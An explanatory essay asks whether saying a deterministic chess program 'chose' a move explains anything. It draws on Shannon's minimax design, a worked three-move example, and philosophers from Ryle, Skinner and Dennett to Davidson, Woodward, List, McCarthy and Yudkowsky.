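# Choice as an explanation of what chess programs and other goal-directed machines do

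## The question, and how a chess program picks a move

A chess program takes a position on the board and returns a legal move. People, including programmers, describe such programs as they would human players, saying that the program chose to give up its queen or preferred the bishop to the knight. Yet a simple chess program is deterministic, which means that the same position produces the same move every time, and anyone with the code and enough patience could work out the move beforehand on paper. The question is whether "chose" gives the cause of the move or only restates that the machine played this move and no other, without explaining why.

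In June 2008, readers of two blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, debated this question. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Timeless Control*, argued that people control the future even if physics determines it, because their decisions help determine it. One reader, Hopefully Anonymous, suspected that human choice is an illusion, like some of what people seem to see. Another, Cyan, answered with an example borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The example is a deterministic chess program that does not learn, so anyone can play the same game against it repeatedly. Anyone can also inspect the program as it runs and see it build trees of moves and replies and score the positions it reaches. The program has no means of having illusory experiences, so nobody can dismiss its choosing as one, yet Cyan held that it still makes sense to discuss the reasons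 for its moves. On this view, making a choice is the same thing as running a decision-making algorithm.

Hopefully Anonymous, a reader, liked the example but drew the opposite conclusion from it. To this reader, the program seemed like a billiard ball, and free will seemed like the "god of the gaps", a name for causes nobody has traced yet. Hopefully Anonymous asked why, if the program chooses, we shouldn't also say that a fire made a good choice to burn in one place and a bad choice to burn in another. Cyan first replied that a fire computes nothing, but conceded the point when Hopefully Anonymous noted that someone could arrange a fire's surroundings so that the burning carried out a computation. Cyan then gave a narrower and better answer, that the chess program's action is driven by an explicit evaluation of possible outcomes, which a fire lacks.

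A week later the argument resumed in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), where a reader called Constant held that economics could not do without the concept of choice. Hopefully Anonymous argued that when people say someone has a choice, they are using a mental map on which that person could go more than one way. The map may show several ways only because it leaves out a real preference that settles the matter, so what Constant called choice might be "just a blank section of the map". Constant answered that economics is itself a map, and that removing choice from it would be like removing the ink from a road map. In the same thread, Yudkowsky said of the process of weighing options, "That's a choice, just as much as a calculator is adding numbers".

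A chess program is a good way to test the charge that "choice" only marks missing information. Nobody can list all the preferences that led a shopper to buy apples, but a programmer can print every number in a classical chess program. If the charge were true, "choice" should have nothing left to refer to once the printout is complete. Cyan claims that the printout itself shows the program choosing.

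### Choosing, being free, and explaining

The readers in these threads kept treating three questions as one: whether the machine chooses, whether it is free, and whether saying "it chose" explains anything.

Whether a chess program chooses depends on the definition of choice. A workable definition, close to Cyan's second attempt, is that a choice is a process that represents several possible actions, compares them, and acts on the result. A program that searches through moves meets this definition, while a fire does not. Part of the dispute is whether meeting it is enough for real choice, and Hopefully Anonymous would presumably say that it is not.

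Free will requires more than choice. One commenter under *Timeless Control* remarked that free will concerns choices that could have been different, and that unfree choices are trivially compatible with determinism. Someone with that view can accept everything Cyan says about the chess program and still deny that the program has free will, whatever "could have been different" means for a machine.

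Whether the word "chose" explains a program's move is a separate question from whether the program chooses, and the word's value depends on whether it explains. A person who accepts that the program chooses, in the working sense just given, may still learn nothing from hearing "it chose this move", since that would have been equally true of any other move it played. Treating the program as a chooser may also be a good way to guess its next move, even for someone who thinks that no machine ever chooses. To decide whether the word explains the move, one has to know how the program gets from the position to the move.

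### Listing and scoring

The classic design comes from Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) noted that people generally think skilful chess requires thinking, so a working program would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to narrow their concept of it. The same dilemma applies to "choosing", a word Shannon used freely and in a rather weak sense. He defined a strategy as a process for choosing a move in any given position. His first example was a rule that numbers the legal moves and plays the first on the list, which is choosing only in the sense that it produces a move.

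His program stores the board as 64 numbers, one for each square. Zero stands for an empty square, 1 to 6 for the six kinds of White piece, and −1 to −6 for the Black ones. Another number records whose turn it is. A move is little more than a pair of squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

The program finds the legal moves by running a separate routine for each kind of piece. The bishop's routine steps one square along a diagonal and reads the number stored there. If the square is empty, the routine adds that move to a list and takes another step. If the square holds an enemy piece, it adds the capture and stops. If it reaches a friendly piece or the edge of the board, it stops without adding a move. Whenever it stops, it goes on to the next diagonal. A controlling routine runs the appropriate routine for each of the program's pieces, then tries out each listed move and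 removes any that would leave the program's own king in check. The remaining moves are the program's options, meaning actions that it represents as available, though it will take only one of them.

With these routines alone, the machine could play legal chess by picking moves from the list at random. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and generally gave checkmate in four or five moves. The random player has alternatives in its memory but never compares them, so by the working definition it does not choose.

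What it lacks is an evaluation function, a rule that gives a chess position a number saying how good it is for one side. Shannon offered one in which higher numbers favour White. Write P for the position and f(P) for its score. To get the score, the program takes White's count of each feature below, subtracts Black's count, multiplies the difference by the weight, and adds up the results:

| Feature | Weight |
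|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Badly placed pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
| Mobility (number of legal moves) | 0.1 |

Shannon left the list open because he thought many other terms belonged in it. If White has a rook where Black has a knight, White has four more legal moves than Black, and everything else is equal, the position scores 5 − 3 + 0.4, or +2.4. The king's value of 200 is an artificial figure, large enough that checkmate outweighs all the other terms combined.

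Shannon called the smaller weights rough estimates and gave the formula only as an illustration. He also observed that changing the weights changes the machine's style, and that a heavy penalty for positional weaknesses produces a positional player.

The scores are approximate because exact ones would take too long to compute. In principle, a machine could find out whether any position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. But a typical position allows about 30 moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. Shannon estimated that a machine examining one line of play per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. It must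 choose carefully where to stop. If it applied the formula halfway through an exchange of queens, when White is briefly a queen up, it would credit White with nine points that Black is about to take back.

### Minimax and the three-move example

Scoring the position right after White's own move would not be enough, since Black then replies, and Black prefers low numbers. Minimax search deals with this by picking the move whose worst outcome, after the opponent's best reply, is best. In symbols, let M_i be one of White's moves and M_ij one of Black's replies to it. White plays the M_i that gives the largest value of

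min_j f(M_ij M_i P)

where M_ij M_i P is the position after both moves. For each of White's moves the program finds the lowest score Black can reach, and then it takes the move for which this lowest score is highest. To look further ahead it alternates the two steps, lowest for Black and highest for White, and works back from the far ends of the tree to the position on the board.

Shannon drew a small tree to show the idea, with three moves for White and three replies to each. A still smaller one is enough for the question about choice. White may play A, B or C. Black has two replies to each, and the evaluation function gives the six resulting positions these values:

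| White's move | Value after Black's first reply | Value after Black's second reply | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −5 | −5 |
| B | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| C | 0 | +4 | 0 |

By Shannon's weights, +3 means being a knight or bishop ahead, and −5 means being a rook behind. Move A wins White a piece only if Black answers badly; a competent Black will choose the second reply, which leaves White a rook down. Move C could lead to +4, but a competent Black will not allow that either. Move B can't gain White much, but it guarantees at least +1. The lowest values for A, B and C are −5, +1 and 0, and the program plays B because its lowest value is the highest of the three.

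The result depends on the rule for comparing moves as much as on the six numbers. This program plays B because it compares worst cases. A program that compared averages would find −1 for A, +1.5 for B and +2 for C, and would play C, which would be sensible against an opponent who replied at random. A program that compared only best cases would also play C.

If the same position comes up tomorrow, the program will play B again. Shannon noted that an opponent who had found a win could therefore repeat it forever, so he suggested letting the machine pick at random among moves of nearly equal value. He also pointed out that the designer can in principle calculate the machine's move in any position, although in practice this would take far too long.

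### Skipping part of the tree

Plain minimax is slow. Looking three moves ahead for each side requires about a billion evaluations. On Shannon's very optimistic assumption of one evaluation per microsecond, choosing a single move would take more than 16 minutes. Much of that work is unnecessary, and the small tree shows why.

Suppose the program works through the table from top to bottom and left to right. It scores both replies to A and records −5. It scores both replies to B and records +1, so White now has a move that guarantees +1. Then it turns to C, and the first reply scores 0. Black can therefore hold White to 0 or less after C, so C cannot be better than B, whatever the second reply is worth. The program stops there and plays B without computing the +4.

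This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two bounds it updates as it searches. Alpha is the value White has already secured elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the corresponding value for Black. In a tree this shallow, only alpha leads to any pruning.

Shannon's paper does not include alpha-beta pruning. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, first formulated the idea at the Dartmouth summer conference of 1956, though without a formal specification, according to *The historical development of computer chess and its impact on artificial intelligence*. The same history reports a proof that the method returns the same move as full minimax, or one of equal value. McCarthy later remarked that human players prune in this way too, but that early chess programmers, including Turing and Shannon, had failed to notice it. ChessProgramming.org reproduces the passage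 as *Template:Quote McCarthy on Alpha-Beta*. He thought people were bad at identifying the rules of thumb they use. If he was right, a player's account of how he chose a move may leave out a good part of how he did it.

The order of the search affects how much the shortcut saves, but the program picks B in each of the three orders below. Working down the table, it scores five of the six positions. If it started with B and then happened to look first at Black's strongest reply to each of the other moves, it would score only four. If it searched C, then A, then B, with the replies in the order shown, it would score all six.

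### Changing one number

If Black's second reply to A were worth +2 to White instead of −5, perhaps because a White pawn now guards the rook, the replies to A would be worth +3 and +2. The lowest value for A would then be +2. B would still guarantee +1 and C would still guarantee 0, so the program would play A.

The program no longer plays B, even though nothing about B has changed. Some other changes to the original tree would make no difference. If the +4 under C were +40, the program would still play B, because Black would still answer C with the reply worth 0. Raising the +3 under A by any amount wouldn't help A either, because Black would still choose the reply worth −5.

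### Four answers to "why B?"

In the original table, with the −5 in place, the program played B. There are at least four possible answers to why it did, and people who agree on every number in the table can disagree about which one explains the move.

A spectator might say that the program chose B. In the working sense of "chose", this is true, because the program represented three moves, compared them and acted on the result.

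A chess commentator might say that the program wanted to avoid losing a piece. That loss is the −5 under A, which C would also have avoided. The evaluation function scores a position lower when a rook is missing, and the search favors moves that lead to higher scores, though no line of the code is labeled "wanting".

The programmer's answer would be that B had the highest minimum value: +1, against 0 for C and −5 for A.

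An engineer with a recording of the hardware could also answer by listing, step by step, the order in which the transistors switched, from the arrival of the position to the output of the move. If the program had searched the same tree starting with C, the recording would have been different, but the move would still have been B.

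## What makes an explanation empty

The spectator who says that the program chose B may be giving a true answer that explains nothing. The standard example of such an answer comes from Molière's seventeenth-century French comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, in which a panel of doctors questions a candidate for a medical degree in a mock examination. When one doctor asks why opium makes people sleep, the candidate replies that it contains a sleep-inducing power, which by its nature relaxes the senses. The chorus declares him worthy of joining the profession. It also approves when he says that rhubarb and senna purge bile because they contain a purgative power. According to Hutchison's *Dormitive virtues, scholastic qualities, and the new philosophies*, Molière was alluding to the late medieval doctrine of qualities, to which many of his contemporaries objected.

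The doctor already knew that opium makes people sleep, since he asked why it does. The candidate only restated that fact with a noun, as a power that opium has. He could do the same for any drug and any effect. If opium kept people awake, he would have said it had a power of wakefulness.

Still, the candidate made a claim that could have been wrong, which was that the cause lay in the opium rather than in the patient or the occasion. If patients only ever took opium at bedtime, from a doctor who promised them a good night's sleep, the late hour or the promise might have been what sent them to sleep. One could check by giving some patients opium at noon and others a harmless powder, without telling them which they had taken. If only those who took opium fell asleep, the candidate would be right. He was right, and chemists later extracted morphine, which makes people drowsy, from opium. His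 answer correctly identified where to look for the cause, but he and the chorus treated it as if nothing remained to be explained.

### Dispositions

Some good explanations look rather like the candidate's. Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, discussed them in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). If a stone hits a pane of glass and the glass breaks, one can explain why by saying that the stone hit it, or that the glass was brittle. The impact is an event that happened just before the glass broke. Brittleness is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. On Ryle's account, someone who calls the glass brittle is saying that it would shatter if something struck it hard, not reporting a hidden event inside it. He compared such statements to tickets, because they entitle people to infer one fact from another.

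Ryle treated many explanations of human behaviour in the same way. A man who boasts to a stranger out of vanity need not have felt a pang of vanity that caused the boast. The boast fits his pattern of doing whatever he thinks will win admiration whenever he gets the chance. Someone who knows this will expect him to boast again at the next party.

A chess commentator who has watched the program pass up risky chances in dozens of games might say that it played B because it is cautious. Listeners would then know roughly what to expect in tomorrow's position, but they would learn nothing about it from hearing only that the program chose B today.

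Dispositions can explain only so much, since knowing that glass is brittle doesn't tell anyone what property of glass makes it shatter. A disposition can also be so narrow that it covers only the case at hand. "It has a tendency to play B in exactly this position" is true of the program, but it explains no more than saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

### Skinner's case against inner choosers

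The Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner thought most talk of inner mental causes had the same fault as the candidate's answer. He was the most influential advocate of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls psychological behaviourism, which explains behaviour by outside stimuli and a history of learning. If a hungry rat gets food for pressing a lever while a light is on, it becomes more likely to press the lever in that situation. Psychologists call this reinforcement, and Skinner thought it made talk of the rat's hopes unnecessary.

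Skinner saw "nothing wrong with an inner explanation as such" (*Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 3*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation), but he objected that events inside a system are hard to observe, so people can assign properties to them without justification. In another passage, also posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2016), he pointed out how easily people discover that a mental process has exactly the properties needed to account for the behaviour. For example, if "the instinct of nest-building" refers only to the fact that certain birds tend to build nests, it can't explain why they build them, and Skinner called such an instinct an explanatory fiction (*Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 9*).

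Skinner also regarded "because he has made a choice" as a stock phrase that comes too easily. His case against an inner chooser can be set out in steps:

1. People infer the chooser from the behaviour, and give it whatever properties the behaviour requires.
2. A cause inferred in this way adds nothing to a description of the behaviour.
3. If the chooser is a small agent inside the larger one, its choosing needs explaining just as much as the original behaviour did.
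4. Once people have named the chooser, they stop looking for the causes that they could find and change, which lie in the environment and in past learning.
5. A science of behaviour should therefore do without choosers.

Skinner illustrated the regress in step 3 with a television cartoon about a man who pricks his finger. Signals run up his nerves to a screen in his brain, where a little man sees them and pulls a lever, and the finger moves away. The cartoon doesn't explain the little man's behaviour. Explaining that would take another cartoon with another little man, and so on.

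The chess program is a problem for step 1. A programmer can see in the printout that the program compared three moves, and doesn't have to infer this from the move it made. The program also doesn't contain an inner player looking at an inner board. Skinner's argument is stronger when nobody can look inside, as was nearly always the case with the people and animals he had in mind.

### Dennett's reply

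Dennett (1981) replied to Skinner in "Skinner Skinned", an essay in *Brainstorms*. He complained that Skinner disdained arguments, so Dennett had to reconstruct one for him, and he called its imagined author "phantom-Skinner". He first set aside several objections that Skinner had raised but elsewhere played down or contradicted, such as that mental events are private or that scientists can only infer them. That left the charge of emptiness and the regress of little men.

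Dennett accepted that some explanations are as empty as the opium candidate's, but denied that all explanations by belief and desire are. Suppose Tom is on the uptown bus because he wants to go to Macy's, a department store, and believes it is uptown. It would be empty to explain this by saying he has a special affinity for uptown buses. The explanation by belief and desire is better because it connects the bus ride with other things he would do. For example, if someone convinced him that Macy's had moved downtown, he would presumably get off.

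Dennett also accepted part of Skinner's point about little men, since an explanation by beliefs and desires takes Tom's rationality for granted and so can't explain it. But he thought psychology could still use beliefs and desires along the way, even if it can't end with them. He compared them to the gene. Geneticists worked successfully for years knowing a gene only as whatever passes on a heritable trait, and they did nothing wrong as long as they didn't claim that the explanation was finished. A gene was a better explanation than a nest-building instinct because a breeder who inferred a gene from one generation of peas could use it to predict the next, whereas the instinct predicts only more nest-building.

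Dennett then accused Skinner of the same fault. In his example, a man who has never been robbed hands his wallet to an armed robber. Skinner has to say that the man was rewarded for similar behaviour in similar situations in the past. But Skinner has no record of these situations and can say only that they must have been similar in whatever way his theory requires. Dennett called this an external version of the sleep-inducing power.

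His chess example makes the same point. Two programs that learn from experience play each other all night, and nobody records the games. By morning both play much better. An opponent can still predict their moves fairly well by looking for the best ones, but Skinner's method needs a history of rewarded moves, which is lost. Skinner could borrow the opponent's prediction and then say the program must have been rewarded for something similar during the night, but his only reason would be that his theory requires it. The example shows that people can invent a past as easily as an inner chooser, though it doesn't show that explanations by inner causes are good ones.

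Dennett ends his reply by arguing that a mechanical explanation does not always explain away apparent intelligence. He quotes the example of a wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. An experimenter once got her to do this forty times. Her apparent forethought was a fixed routine, so in this case the explanation did explain it away. Dennett thought that Skinner, who had spent his career explaining away the apparent intelligence of pigeons, wrongly expected every explanation to do the same. For Dennett, the wasp looks less clever because the explanation is so simple, and she would still have looked rather clever if it had been a long and intricate account of her inner workings.

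Simplicity may not be quite the right test, however, because the three-move program is simple too. A more telling difference is that the wasp's routine stays the same however many times she has already inspected the burrow, while the program's move depends on the scores it computes. Either way, Skinner's complaint justifies examining each explanation that appeals to a chooser, but not banning them all.

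### Can a reason be a cause?

Skinner objected that inner causes are too easy to invent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the behaviourist tradition also includes a mistrust of the idea that beliefs and desires cause behaviour at all. The American philosopher A. I. Melden argued for a similar conclusion in *Free Action* (1961), but on grounds of meaning. A cause has to be distinct from its effect, so one should be able to describe the cause without mentioning the effect, as one can describe a spark without mentioning the explosion. But when a driver raises his arm to signal a turn, nobody can state his motive without mentioning the signal he wanted to give. Stating the motive describes more fully what he was doing, which was signalling rather than stretching. Melden concluded that the motive is too closely tied to the action to be its cause. If he was right, "it preferred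 B" could never state what caused the program to play B.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson replied in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He agreed that giving a reason redescribes an action, but thought it could also give the cause. One of his arguments was that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. It is hard to say what "for that reason" adds unless it means the reason caused the action. For example, suppose a chess program's search finds B to be the best move, but a fault in the output routine makes it always print the second move on the list, which happens to be B. The program has computed a reason to play B, and it plays B, but the computation didn't produce the move.

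Davidson answered the point about meaning by saying that events cause other events however anyone describes them. If a short circuit caused a fire, then "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true because of its wording, but the short circuit still caused the fire. Similarly, an engineer could describe the program's preference for B as a pattern of charges in memory, without mentioning chess. That description has no connection in meaning with the move, but the preference it describes still made the output routine print B.

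Many philosophers of action came to agree with Davidson, but his reply doesn't make the spectator's explanation informative. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" doesn't help anyone prevent the next fire. Similarly, "It chose B" can refer to the real cause of the move without helping the listener understand it.

Davidson himself later described a case in which a reason causes an action in the wrong way. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His wish caused the fall, but he didn't let go on purpose. One needs to know how the wish led to the fall to distinguish the climber from a murderer.

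### Placeholders and sketches

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave an influential account of such steps in "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000). They described a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to a finishing condition. In the chess program, the starting condition is a position and the finishing condition is a move. Scientists often know only part of a mechanism. The three philosophers called an incomplete description a mechanism sketch if it has gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill.

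In "When Mechanistic Models Explain" (2006), Craver called the words that people put in these gaps filler terms. His examples include "encode", "process" and "represent". A biologist who writes that a cell processes a signal has said that something happens between the signal and the response, without saying what. Craver didn't object to this if the biologist admits that the word marks a gap and intends to fill it, or if others already know how to fill it. Filler terms do harm when they make people think they understand something they don't.

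This is close to what Dennett said about genes, and it changes how we should judge Molière's candidate. A pharmacist who said that opium contains something that causes sleep, and then started separating its ingredients to find it, would be using almost the same words as the candidate, but as a placeholder for the unknown ingredient.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver (2011), in "Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience", applied the idea to psychology. Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into smaller tasks, such as storing a word and then retrieving it, without saying which parts of the brain carry them out. Some philosophers held that such explanations are complete without this information. Piccinini and Craver argued that they are mechanism sketches, which become full explanations once someone identifies the parts that do each task. "It lists the moves, scores them and compares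 the scores" would be a sketch of this kind. Shannon's routines fill in much of it, and the circuits that run those routines fill in more. One may doubt that an explanation of a chess move has to include the circuits, but on either view someone who says "it chose" still has to explain how.

### What-if questions

An explanation can be useful even if it has large gaps. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation should show how the outcome depends on other factors, so that we can tell how it would have differed if one of them had been different. The dependence has to hold under intervention, which means changing the factor from outside in a way that can affect the outcome only through that factor. A barometer usually falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause a storm, so the reading helps to predict the storm without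 explaining it.

On this account, explanations can be more or less empty. Molière's candidate can answer one what-if question, because his explanation implies that the patient would have stayed awake without the opium. He can't say what would happen if someone doubled the dose or removed one of the ingredients, but a chemist who knows about morphine can say a good deal about both.

Woodward's demand is different from the demand for a mechanism. Someone with no access to the program's code could give it hundreds of slightly altered positions and record its moves. They would learn how changes on the board affect the move, and could answer many what-if questions without knowing anything about the program's parts.

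### Four tests for "it chose B"

These arguments suggest four tests for any claim that a machine chose, wanted or preferred something:

1. Is there evidence for the claim other than the behaviour that it is supposed to explain?
2. Does the claim rule anything out?
3. Does it answer what-if questions?
4. Can someone spell it out in parts that do not themselves choose?

A claim can do well on some of these and badly on others. People could explain broken windows by brittleness long before anyone knew how the structure of glass makes it brittle. Having no evidence apart from the behaviour, or ruling nothing out, is much worse than not knowing the mechanism, because then nobody could ever discover that the claim was wrong.

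Suppose the spectator has seen only this one move and says that the program chose B. The spectator would have said "it chose A" or "it chose C" just as readily, so the claim doesn't rule out any move. In the working sense of "chose", it does rule out some kinds of machine, such as Shannon's random player, which could also have played B. Molière's candidate achieved about as much by placing the cause in the opium. The spectator might offer one what-if answer, that if the program had chosen C it would have played C, but this is true by definition unless there is a way to tell what the program chose besides seeing what it played. The spectator also hasn't named any parts of the program.

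The commentator who calls the program cautious gives a better explanation. The evidence for caution comes from earlier games, and "cautious" would be a poor description if the program had gambled on A. The description also lets us roughly predict what the program would do in other positions, though it doesn't explain how the program does it.

A filled-in version might be "It chose B because it compares its moves by their worst outcomes, and B's worst outcome, +1, is better than A's −5 or C's 0." The programmer can find the numbers and the comparison in memory before the move appears. The explanation rules out A and C in this position, and if the program had played C, the programmer would have needed another explanation, perhaps that it was comparing averages. The programmer can also use it to answer the what-if questions about the table, including why raising the −5 can change the move while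 raising the +4 cannot. Even the question of what would have happened if the program had chosen C now has some content, because the search stores its result before the output routine reads it. If an engineer changed the stored result from B to C before it was read, a working program would play C, while the broken one that always prints the second move would still play B. The program's parts are routines that list moves, add up weights and keep the larger or smaller of two numbers, and none of them chooses a chess move.

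Skinner could accept all of this and suggest replacing "chose" with "played" in the filled-in version. The explanation would lose nothing, because "chose" in the working sense only summarises what the rest of the sentence states in full.

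## What it means for a deterministic machine to have options

To say that the program chose B because A and C had worse worst outcomes is to treat A and C as moves it might have played. A sceptic can reply that the program was always going to play B in that position, so A and C were never real options. Yudkowsky wrote *Possibility and Could-ness* partly because he expected people to raise this objection whenever he spoke of machines making choices. The argument behind it has three premises:

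1. Nothing makes a choice unless it can do something other than what it does.
2. In a deterministic machine, only one course of events is physically possible from any given state.
3. If only one course of events is physically possible, the machine can't do anything else.

If all three are true, a deterministic machine never makes a choice.

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, the philosopher Christian List (2011) examined a similar argument about free will in people. He pointed out that determinism gives us only premise 2. Premise 3 is a further claim, which he called the linking assumption. This assumption is easy to overlook because "only one thing can happen" sounds much like "it can do only one thing".

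Premise 2 is true, or nearly true, of a simple chess program. Some philosophers reject premise 1. Martin Luther supposedly said that he could do no other when he reaffirmed his criticism of the Catholic Church, yet he took full responsibility for doing so. List keeps the premise and takes Luther to have meant that he couldn't give way without betraying his values. The working definition of choice seems not to need premise 1, since a process can represent and compare several actions even if it will only ever carry out one. But a sceptic is unlikely to accept a definition that leaves out what is in dispute. Premise 3 is therefore the better one to challenge, and whether it is true depends on what "can" means.

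On an older view, which List associates with G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer, people can do whatever they would succeed in doing if they tried or chose to. By this test, the program can play move A, because its output routine would have printed A if its search had picked A. List thinks the test is too easy to pass. A man might be so afraid of snakes that he could never bring himself to try to touch one. His arm works, so he would succeed if he tried, but most people would say that he can't touch the snake. The sceptic can similarly say that the program can't play A, even though it would have printed A if its search had picked it.

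### Legal moves and thrown rocks

David McAllester (2005), a professor of artificial intelligence, gave a simpler answer in *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* He compared a person who has not yet decided with a chess program that has not finished calculating. The computer could move a certain pawn, he wrote, if "could" means that the move is a legal option. A machine can have options in this sense and still select one by a deterministic computation, and McAllester thought that being free is just having options.

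A reader using the name Homin objected that a thrown rock would then have free will too, because it has the "option" of going one way or another, and the angle and speed of the throw "choose" its path.

McAllester also mentioned that a chess program considers individual moves and works out their consequences. This answers Homin better than saying that rocks have no rule book. Move A is an option for the program because the program put it on a list and then used the list, while nothing in the rock corresponds to the paths it doesn't take. The rule book isn't enough because, if the rules of chess gave a program its options, a program that always plays the first legal move on its list would have as many options as one that searches.

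People also don't consider every legal move. Another commenter, an International Master, recalled telling McAllester in the 1980s that he usually considered two or three moves in a position. McAllester couldn't believe the number was so low. The master had perhaps thirty legal moves but consciously chose among only those few.

### A branching theory inside a deterministic machine

John McCarthy worked out the same idea in logic in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002). He divided the process that determines an action into two parts. The first computes the possible actions and their consequences, and the second decides which consequence is preferable and carries out the action that leads to it. Both parts are deterministic, but the first uses a non-deterministic theory, meaning one that gives the result of each action without specifying which action will occur.

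He wrote this in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing actions. Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if action a takes place in situation s. Occurs(e, s) means that event e does take place in s. For an actor with two possible actions, a1 and a2, the theory has two formulas:

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)), and otherwise a2

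In McCarthy's example, greedy John will have $2 million if he takes action A1 and $1 million if he takes A2. These two facts don't determine what John will do. If we add that he always prefers to be richer, it follows that he takes A1.

The chess program works the same way, with three actions. The table of moves, replies and scores is the branching theory, and the rule for comparing worst cases picks one branch. McCarthy noted that the results an agent computes are entries in some approximate model, not full states of the world. In Shannon's program, for example, the result of playing A is a new set of 64 numbers, one for each square.

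For McCarthy, the alternatives belong to a theory that the machine uses to arrive at the one move it makes. A machine that reacts directly to its situation uses no such theory. Blinking protects the eye, but people blink without comparing the results of blinking and not blinking. Someone who weighs a short cut through some bushes against the risk of a scratched eye does compare results. McCarthy thought that practice often turns comparison into reaction, because comparing is slow.

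McCarthy thought it might be possible to find out which animals compare consequences, and proposed an experiment. An ape pushes a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The experimenter has set each baffle to deflect the prize one way or the other, and the ape can see the whole apparatus. There are 64 ways to set the baffles, and an ape might learn by trial and error which way to push the lever for 32 of them. If it then got the other 32 right straight away, McCarthy would conclude that it could predict the bounces.

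### "I can, but I won't"

In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) separated having choices from being conscious of them. The set of things an agent P can achieve in a situation s is Poss(P, s) = {x | Can(P, x, s)}. Knowing about that set requires more structure inside P.

He defined "can" using deterministic machines that send signals to one another along wires. To find out whether a machine can bring about a result, we cut its output wires and send our own signals in place of its outputs. If some sequence of signals leads to the result, the machine can bring it about.

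His example has three machines, all starting in state 0. Machine 2 is a counter. At each step it adds the signal from machine 1 and twice the signal from machine 3. Machine 1 sends a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every step after that, while machine 3 always sends 0. The counter therefore goes from 0 to 2, then to 3, 4 and so on, and never reaches 1.

If we cut machine 1's wire and send a 1 at the first step, the counter shows 1. Machine 1 can therefore make the counter show 1, but it won't. Machine 3 can't make the counter show 1, whatever signal we send after cutting its wire instead, because machine 1 still sends its 2 and the counter never goes down.

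This example directly answers premise 3. In the only physically possible course of events, the counter never shows 1, yet machine 1 can do something that machine 3 can't. Similarly, the chess program won't play A, but it can, because if we cut the wire from the program to the board and send "A", move A appears on the board.

What a person can do depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut further in, where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can no longer do that, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If we cut deeper still, where decisions leave some imagined organ of will, he can't dial the President's secret number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy noted that if we kept narrowing the notion, a person could do only what he actually does, and "can"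 would be superfluous. He thought several of these notions were useful and none was the best. Premise 3 relies on the narrowest notion.

What a machine can do, in this sense, depends mainly on its place in the system, not on what is inside it. A random player in the program's place could also play move A. A chess program can achieve a great deal from its place, but it has little information about its options as a set because it scores moves one at a time. A human player may notice that a position is cramped, with few moves that aren't disastrous. Shannon's mobility term captures a little of this by counting the available moves, but it includes the disastrous ones.

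### Labelling what can be reached

Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* starts with simple planning programs, which look for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In forward chaining, the method he describes, the planner keeps a growing collection of the states it has found a way to reach.

For example, suppose a knight stands alone on a three-by-three board, with columns a to c and rows 1 to 3. A knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side. The knight starts on a1, and the goal is to reach a3.

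1. The planner labels the knight's two moves from a1, to b3 and to c2, as "reachable". It needs no further reason than that they are moves.
2. It passes the label on to the results of those moves, so the squares b3 and c2 are now "reachable". It also records which move led to each.
3. From b3 the knight can go on to c1, and from c2 it can go on to a3, so the planner labels c1 and a3.
4. Since a3 is the goal, the planner follows its record back to the start and outputs "c2, then a3".

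The knight never visits b3 or c1, although both have the label. If the goal were the centre square, the label would spread to all eight outer squares and then stop, because no knight's move on this board ends in the centre. The label therefore distinguishes b3, where the knight could go but doesn't, from the centre, where it couldn't go.

Yudkowsky suggested that human brains run something similar, and that the feeling of being able to do something is how the label feels from inside. He argued that people mistake the label for a feature of the world, and so think determinism must remove it. He cited no experiments for this conjecture about psychology, but the planner works as described whether or not he is right about people.

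A reader, Joseph Knecht, objected that explaining "could" as "reachable" is circular, because "reachable" means "able to be reached" and Yudkowsky had challenged his readers to explain "could" without words like "can", "able" or "possible". Yudkowsky replied that the procedure doesn't depend on the word, and that Knecht could call the label "fizzbin" instead. The planner labels all actions fizzbin, then labels the reliable consequences of anything fizzbin as fizzbin too, keeping track of the actions. If the goal ever gets the label, the planner outputs the actions that led to it.

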